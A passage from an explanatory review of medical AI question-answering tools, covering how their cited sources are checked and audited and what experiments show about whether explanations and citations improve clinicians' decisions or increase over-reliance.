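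People disagree about such cases too. Three annotators with biomedical training rated 100 pairs on the five-point scale and then discussed their differences to reach a consensus. Their first ratings matched that consensus in only 54, 57 and 69 cases. When the scale was reduced to three categories (support, contradiction and neither), the matches rose to 73, 75 and 78. A checker that agrees with the labels 73% of the time may therefore be close to the limit of what the labels can measure.

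Jin and colleagues examined 100 apparent errors by each version of Med-V1 and attributed 68 and 71 of them, respectively, to ambiguous labels or badly worded claims. This suggests that the checker performs better than its 73% score. However, they reviewed only cases in which the checker and the label differed, so they would have missed any in which both were wrong in the same way.

No checker of this kind assesses the quality of the cited study. Med-V1 would give a claim the same +2 whether the trial had 40 patients or 40,000, as long as the abstract matched the claim.

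Another method checks the claim against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them, instead of the cited source. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called FAITH. It reduces each claim to two concepts and a relation, such as "dry cough – symptom of – bronchiectasis", and finds the shortest path between those two in a graph of 3.4 million concepts. The claim scores higher if the path is short, avoids very general concepts, and uses relations similar in meaning to the one claimed.

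FAITH's scores correlated fairly well with 20 British clinicians' ratings of answers to 16 questions (0.696, where 1 is perfect). When clinicians picked the worst claim in an answer, it was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time, though in an answer with seven or eight claims, chance alone would often put it there. FAITH also leaves out any claim whose concepts it can't find in the database, so claims about a new drug would go unchecked. It would reduce the claim about drug A to "drug A – prevents – stroke", dropping the patient's age, and the result would be the same whichever paper the system had cited.

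### From claims to answers

SourceCheckup's two figures for GPT-4o with search, 30% of statements and nearly half of answers, describe the same output. Published rates often look inconsistent because some count claims and others count answers. If each claim in an answer has the same chance of support and the claims are independent, then

share of answers fully supported = (share of claims supported)^(number of claims)

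With 90% of claims supported and eight claims per answer, this gives 0.9⁸, or 43%. Longer answers do much worse:

| Claims supported | 3 claims per answer | 8 claims | 25 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 43% | 7% |
| 95% | 86% | 66% | 28% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 78% |

A rate per answer penalizes a system for writing more, even if each of its claims is as reliable as a rival's. GPT-5, with 19 to 36 claims per answer, would score poorly on this measure. A system can inflate a rate per claim, however, by adding obvious statements ("stroke is a serious condition") with good references.

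The proportion of unsupported claims does not determine how many answers are fully supported, because that also depends on how the unsupported claims are distributed. In practice, whether one claim in an answer is supported is seldom independent of whether the others are. For example, 100 answers with eight claims each might contain 80 unsupported claims. If all 80 are in the same ten answers, the other 90 answers are fully supported, but if they are in 80 different answers, only 20 are.

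In Wu and colleagues' results, unsupported statements seem to cluster within answers. With 70% of statements supported, only 24% of four-statement answers would be fully supported if failures were independent, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. Perhaps most failures fell in a few long answers, or perhaps a bad search left every statement that relied on it unsupported. In either case, a doctor who finds one unsupported claim should be more suspicious of the rest of that answer.

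### Is the source adequate for this patient?

The study from the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy found failures of this kind in OpenEvidence. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarized research that did not apply. The references may well have been real and the summary accurate, but the evidence would have been about a different problem from the doctor's. The tool also made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication.

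The paper had appeared by June 2026. According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note by health librarians in Wisconsin, the researchers ran specific queries about drug treatment and closely examined how the tool summarized its sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked. Because the researchers chose the queries, the results can show that such errors happen but not how often.

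The two errors call for different precautions. A doctor or pharmacist can check a dose against the drug's official label in about a minute. Recognising that a study doesn't apply to the patient is harder, especially for a doctor from another field. The journal's name doesn't help much. Lotan and colleagues found that most of OpenEvidence's references were recent and high-impact, but a new trial in a leading journal can still have enrolled nobody like the patient.

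OpenEvidence introduced a feature in July 2026 that addresses part of this. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) says the feature shows how certain the cited evidence is, so that a small observational study no longer looks equal to a large blinded trial. The company adapted it from GRADE, the method the World Health Organization and many guideline committees use. GRADE has four levels of certainty, from very low to high. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Raters then lower the level for problems such as bias, conflicting results, imprecision or indirectness (the patients or treatments studied differ from those in question).

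For the general question of whether drug A prevents recurrent stroke, a rater might lower the evidence from high to moderate for imprecision, because the margin of error just includes no benefit. For the 84-year-old, the same rater could lower it again, to low, for indirectness. So the doctor needs to know whether the grade applies to the drug in general or to this patient. In its press release, OpenEvidence promises a grade that reflects "the safety with which physicians can apply that evidence", but a grade for the drug in general would make the trial look more useful for this patient than it is. A single grade for a whole answer could also hide one weakly supported claim among several strong ones.

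GRADE involves a lot of judgement. BMJ Best Practice warns that nobody can apply it mechanically, and that two people may reasonably reach different conclusions about the same evidence. That doesn't rule out automation, and *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for it from the group behind GRADE. But the main advantage of GRADE is that raters must give reasons for each change of level. A display that shows "low" along with "no patients over 80" would give the doctor much more information than a coloured bar. Before relying on the feature, a hospital should ask how often its grades match those of expert panels, and on which kinds of question it does worst.

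### An audit for a hospital

Published audits go out of date quickly and rarely cover the questions that a particular hospital's doctors ask. A hospital can run its own:

1. Draw 60 questions at random from those its clinicians have really asked, and remove anything that identifies a patient. Record the product's version and the date.
2. Ask each question in a new conversation and save the answer with its references.
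3. Split the answers into claims and list the reference given for each. A language model can do this if a person checks the result.
4. Have two clinically trained readers judge every claim separately, with the full text of the source. They record whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, and whether it is adequate for the patient described.
5. Have the readers also note any missing fact that would change the decision, such as the bleeding risk.
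6. Let the readers settle their differences by discussion, but keep the original judgements.

The readers need a rule for links that lead to the wrong place. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbots' answers about a urological condition, used four categories based on whether the source was the one named and whether it contained the information. One category covers links that open a different page from the one cited, where that page still confirms the claim. Such a link is a nuisance for the doctor but much less dangerous than a citation to a real paper that doesn't contain the claim.

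The hospital should report how well the readers agreed, because poor agreement means that the support rate depends on who did the reading. The percentage of matching judgements is misleading by itself. If both readers mark 90% of claims as supported, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

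With 82% agreement expected by chance, observed agreement of 93% gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.61, which is respectable but leaves many claims in dispute. Seifi and Seyfi's two raters, who did not know which model had produced each reference, reached a kappa of 0.91, but they had the easier task of judging whether references were real and accurate. Readers who judge whether a source supports a claim will probably agree less, as Jin and colleagues' annotators did.

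The margin of error has to allow for clustering. Suppose the 60 answers contain 480 claims and the readers find 90% of them supported. Treating the claims as independent gives a 95% interval of about 87% to 93%. But claims in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. In Seifi and Seyfi's data, Grok invented none of its ten references on one topic and nine out of ten on two others. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

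1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation within answers

With eight claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same answer, the design effect is 2.4. The 480 claims therefore provide only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 86% to 94%. Adding questions is better than picking longer answers because claims from the same answer are correlated.

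Sixty questions are too few to rule out rare but serious errors. If the readers find no dangerous answer among the 60, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. A hospital that worries mainly about doses should draw a separate, larger sample of dosing questions and check only the doses.

At three minutes per claim, each reader needs about 24 hours for the whole audit. An automatic checker could reduce this by selecting suspicious claims for review, though about two out of three flags in the guideline audit were false alarms. The readers would also have to examine a random sample of the claims that the checker passed, because otherwise the hospital would not know how many errors the checker had missed.

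The hospital should repeat the audit after each major update, because a new model or search method can make the results better or worse. With samples of this size, a fall from 90% to 85% could easily be due to chance. Asking the same 60 questions again makes the comparison more precise, because their difficulty doesn't vary between rounds. The hospital should also add some new questions each time, in case the developer has tuned the product on the old ones.

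## Measuring whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Testing whether doctors make better decisions when they see the sources behind a system's answers requires an experiment that includes cases in which the system is wrong. A hospital's audit can establish that the sources exist and support the system's claims, but not whether seeing them improves decisions.

### Acceptance and accuracy

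Suppose doctors use a system that answers 80 of 100 cases correctly. For simplicity, assume that a doctor who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one, and that a doctor who rejects a right answer always makes an error.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| All answers accepted | 84 | 92 |
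| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With explanations, the doctors accept more answers, and a questionnaire would probably show that they trust the system more. But they make no more correct decisions than before, because they accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones. A doctor who accepted every answer without reading it would also be correct in 80 cases.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Without explanations, the doctors accepted 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. With explanations, they accepted 95% and 80%, a gap of 15 points. They became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and moved towards automation bias.

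Under the same assumptions, the doctors' accuracy depends on how often the system is right:

accuracy = (share of answers that are right) × (share of right answers accepted) + (share of answers that are wrong) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

If the system were right in 95% of cases and the doctors behaved as before, explanations would raise the doctors' accuracy from 87.5% to 91.3%, even though they would catch only half as many of the system's errors. Researchers who measured only accuracy would consider this a success. They therefore need to report separately how often doctors accepted the system's right answers and how often they accepted its wrong ones. They also need to consider the harm each error causes, because wrongly giving drug A may cause a bleed, wrongly withholding it may allow a stroke, and these may not be equally bad.

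In practice, a doctor who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoid this problem by recording the doctor's own answer before showing the system's. They then use two measures from earlier research:

relative AI reliance = of the cases where the doctor was wrong and the system right, the share in which the doctor switched to the system's answer

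relative self-reliance = of the cases where the doctor was right and the system wrong, the share in which the doctor kept the original answer

Both should be close to 100%. A doctor who always deferred to the system would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

### Why trust is a poor substitute

Many researchers have measured clinicians' trust rather than their decisions, usually with a questionnaire. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found ten studies that tested how explanations affect trust among practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation.

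An explanation can increase clinicians' trust or improve their decisions without doing both. In one of the ten studies, doctors read X-rays with or without annotations that explained the advice. The annotations made internists and emergency doctors more accurate but had little effect on their trust. In another, 41 practitioners considered recommendations about chemotherapy. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them recognise the incorrect ones. Some practitioners skipped long explanations.

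Even a study that measures decisions can miss over-reliance if all the advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it included only correct advice. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the system will raise their accuracy, including an explanation that would have persuaded them just as well of a wrong answer.

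### Heat maps that showed the model's mistake

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. To include wrong advice, they showed clinicians some predictions from models they had deliberately biased, along with others from a reasonably accurate model. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction.

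| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. The heat maps reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the biased models by about two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

This result is discouraging because the heat maps contained the information the clinicians needed. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients. A clinician who understood the map would have had good reason to ignore the prediction, but even a faithful explanation doesn't help readers who don't recognise what it shows.

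Other experiments with explanations of medical images have found small benefits at most. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain predictions and 82.7% with explanations. That difference was significant, but 20 of the dermatologists did worse with the explanations.

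### Written reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations with 101 American radiologists. The radiologists all diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and typed their diagnoses in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

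| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
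| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

Radiologists who saw the list followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the others, although the radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers do not consider a sixth. A list of alternatives with a short justification for each is close to what the American internist in the interviews wanted, so explanations should not be designed only around what clinicians request.

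Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists notice the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning.

Part of the 12.2-point gain probably came from better answers. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave the short output. Each case is worth five points of a radiologist's score, so the extra correct answer could account for much of the reasoning group's 7.2-point lead over the short-output group.

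The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways and got conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning group still did better. When they kept only the cases in which both were uniformly correct or uniformly incorrect across the formats, the benefit of reasoning over the other formats disappeared. Accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short output and 77.6% without AI. These percentages are consistent with a subset of exactly eight cases, and the scores are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all of them. That leaves little room for a better explanation to help and no wrong advice for clinicians to resist, so the second analysis is weak evidence against a benefit.

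A hospital could reasonably decide from this experiment to have a model like GPT-4 reason before it answers, whatever caused the gain. The experiment is much weaker evidence that reading the reasoning improves a doctor's judgement, and it did not test whether the reasoning was faithful.

### Laypeople, medical students and primary care physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the answer by using one model's predictions and varying only what accompanied them. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

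In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong about two of the images. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
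|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation in words | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanation in words led to the best average and the worst errors. The overall figure is simply the two changes weighted by ten and two:

(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanation would raise average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time. Someone choosing a display by average accuracy would therefore pick this one, even though it leaves people least able to correct the AI when it mistakes a melanoma for a mole.

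In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 images of various skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses for each. Without AI, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a gain of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the explanation in words. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanation made the physicians more accurate.

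Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu argues that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

That is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it seems to. Physicians who were right about one time in nine had few correct diagnoses that the AI could lead them to change. If a physician replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, accuracy would stay the same even though the physician had deferred completely. The measure of deference is similarly weak. Xu and colleagues call people "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right, which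 includes a student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then typed another wrong one. Students know less about skin disease, so more of them would fall into this group even if they were no more willing to defer.

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study started at 73% accuracy, which left much more room for decline, and their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. Physicians are probably harder to mislead than laypeople, but it would be unwise to assume that they can't be misled.

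The explanation in words did help physicians judge their own accuracy. Their confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which of their diagnoses are likely to be wrong can look further or ask a colleague, even if the first diagnosis is no better.

### How far the two experiments conflict

Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a short answer, whereas Xu and colleagues found no such advantage for primary care physicians. The most important difference between the studies is probably that Xu and colleagues held the AI's predictions constant. In the radiology experiment, the format with the most explanation also came from the model run with the most correct answers. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the AI's answers were equally correct, they found no clear advantage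 either.

The readers also differed in expertise. The radiologists were working in their own field and could check each step of the reasoning against the scan. The primary care physicians were judging skin diseases that they usually failed to identify, so they may have had little knowledge to check the explanation against. If this difference matters, explanations will help least when doctors ask about another specialty, as they often do.

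Chance could explain much of the remaining difference between the two experiments. For the radiologists, the 95% interval for the advantage of reasoning over the short answer is 0.3 to 14.2 points. For the primary care physicians, the interval for the advantage of an explanation in words over the bare prediction is −20.7 to 4.4 points. Both intervals include a benefit of two or three points.

### Showing the AI's answer first

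Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's output from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. But seeing the AI first increased the share of deferential participants in most conditions, including by 19 percentage points among physicians who received the explanation in words. The average increase among laypeople was 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

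Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that researchers suggest a tool should make users commit to a diagnosis before it points out other conditions to consider. Spitzer and colleagues, however, cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis may be hard to persuade, even when the software is right.

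Committing to an answer first also works better for some questions than others. A doctor who asks for the dose of an unfamiliar drug has no answer to commit to. But in the case of the 84-year-old, the doctor could record "probably not" in a few seconds and then notice that the system's answer is different.

In these experiments, the AI's answer and its explanation appeared together. A question-answering system could instead show the evidence first, so that the doctor reads the stroke rates, the bleeding rates and the age limit before seeing "yes". This might keep some of the benefit of independent judgement without asking the doctor to guess, but researchers would need to test it separately.

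### Do people open citations?

Outside medicine, people rarely check the sources behind a chatbot's answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 members of the public each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

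Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (just under 10%). The citations appeared as numbers that revealed a web address only when hovered over, so participants who didn't check could not tell a random citation from a relevant one. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, possibly because checking lowered their trust or because they already doubted the answer.

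In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, the students pointed at about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. They were still satisfied with most of the answers.

Direct measurements of how often clinicians open cited papers at work are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), in which five hospital physicians in Israel submitted 50 real treatment dilemmas and rated answers from GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence. Their satisfaction had little to do with citation quality. About 65% of o1's references did not exist, yet the physicians were no less satisfied with its answers. The simplest explanation is that they did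 not look up most of the references, but the researchers did not record this, and five physicians are a very small sample.

### What physicians do when they read the sources

Chanda and colleagues made sure that physicians looked at the sources. Their tool, CORA, searches guidelines and textbooks on skin disease and shows the passages it used to answer a question. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences in the passages and hid the source titles so that a well-known textbook would not influence the physicians.

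The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA alone correctly answered about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew the sample, so the physicians would probably have scored higher by accepting all of its answers.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both averaged about 64%, but reliance differed greatly depending on what the physicians thought of the sources.

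| Situation | Physician saw at least one supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but about two thirds gave up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the wrong one. The usual advice to check the sources may therefore not be enough, because these physicians had just checked them, with the relevant sentences marked.

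The second row is based on only 48 decisions. More importantly, the physicians themselves decided which sources were supportive after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who were unsure of their original answer may have been more likely both to see support and to switch. If so, their doubt would explain the pattern, and the sources might have had little effect. Chanda and colleagues also had no group that saw CORA's answer without sources, or that reconsidered the question without seeing CORA's answer, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the citations.

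They argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. This seems too strong, because a source can support a claim and still be outdated or wrong for the particular patient. Physicians who judged such a source supportive would have read it correctly, so reading more carefully would not protect them from the wrong answer.

In one randomized trial, *Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI*, Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to answer 16 open questions about four cases using either Arkangel AI, which cites its sources, or traditional search without AI. Specialists who did not know which method a physician had used scored the answers. The median score was 2.83 with the tool and 2.46 without it, and the physicians took about as long either way.

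Only 71 of the 202 physicians who started the trial finished it. If those who found the tool unhelpful were more likely to drop out, the remaining users would look better than typical physicians. After the researchers adjusted for the physicians' backgrounds, the advantage was no longer statistically significant (odds ratio 2.42, interval 0.82 to 7.16). The result is encouraging for the tool as a whole, but the trial did not compare the tool with and without its citations, so it can't show whether the citations helped.

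### A trial of treatment questions

Most of these experiments concern diagnosis, and most use images. But doctors ask OpenEvidence about treatment and drugs more than three times as often as they ask about diagnosis. Drug treatment and its toxicity was also the most common theme in the sample of doctors' questions that Feng and colleagues used to compare OpenEvidence with general models.

A few studies have examined treatment decisions, including the chemotherapy study in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes another, in which clinicians considered AI recommendations for treating sepsis. The clinicians found the AI more useful and felt more confident when its recommendations came with explanations, and they found comparisons between treatments particularly persuasive. But ratings of usefulness and confidence are opinions, and a persuasive comparison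 could support the wrong treatment.

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the evidence separately. A version about treatment might include the question of whether an 84-year-old who had a major bleed last month should take drug A. A panel of specialists would have agreed beforehand that the answer is no.

| Source shown | Beside the right answer, "no" | Beside the wrong answer, "yes" |
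|---|---|---|
| None | Answer only | Answer only |
| On the topic, but doesn't settle the question | The trial, which enrolled nobody over 80 | The same trial |
| Supports the answer | The current guideline | An older guideline, since withdrawn |
| Contradicts the answer | The older guideline | The current guideline |

Each doctor would answer about 20 questions, some outside their specialty, and see a random mix of these combinations of answer and source. If doctors accepted "yes" more often with the trial beside it than with no source, a citation that was merely relevant would be enough to mislead them. If they accepted "yes" less often when the current guideline contradicted it, they would be reading and using the sources.

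On most questions, the doctors would record a decision before and after seeing the system's answer, so that the researchers could compute both measures of reliance. On the rest, they would see the answer first, to test the effect of order. The software would record whether they opened the source and how long they took. Afterwards, the researchers could ask the doctors which patients the trial had enrolled, because a doctor can make the right decision without noticing the age limit.

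The trial would need several hundred doctors. Suppose they keep 65% of their right answers when a wrong one appears without a source, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 50% when a source accompanies it. The usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, is

decisions needed for each kind of source = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

A trial comparing four kinds of source display, including no display, needs about 670 decisions in which the doctor is initially right and the system is wrong. If the system is wrong on a fifth of the questions and doctors are initially right on half of those, each doctor contributes two such decisions out of 20. The trial therefore needs about 335 doctors, or somewhat more because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 clinicians, so this is feasible.

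Treatment questions are harder to score than diagnoses because specialists often disagree. The trial should base its main result on questions where the panel agrees. For close calls, such as the original question about drug A, the researchers could separately score whether the doctor identified the facts that make the decision difficult.

An error rate of one in five may also make doctors more suspicious than they would be of a product that is wrong less often. They would then be less likely to follow wrong answers in the trial than in practice. Lowering the rate to one in 20 would make the trial more realistic but require about four times as many doctors.

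Planting wrong answers in the care of real patients would be unethical, but a company that already serves hundreds of thousands of clinicians could randomly show some of them a different layout, such as one that puts the trial's age limit beside the answer, and record how often they open the source. Independent specialists could then review a sample of the answers for errors and, with suitable consent and privacy protection, check patients' records to see whether clinicians had followed the wrong ones.
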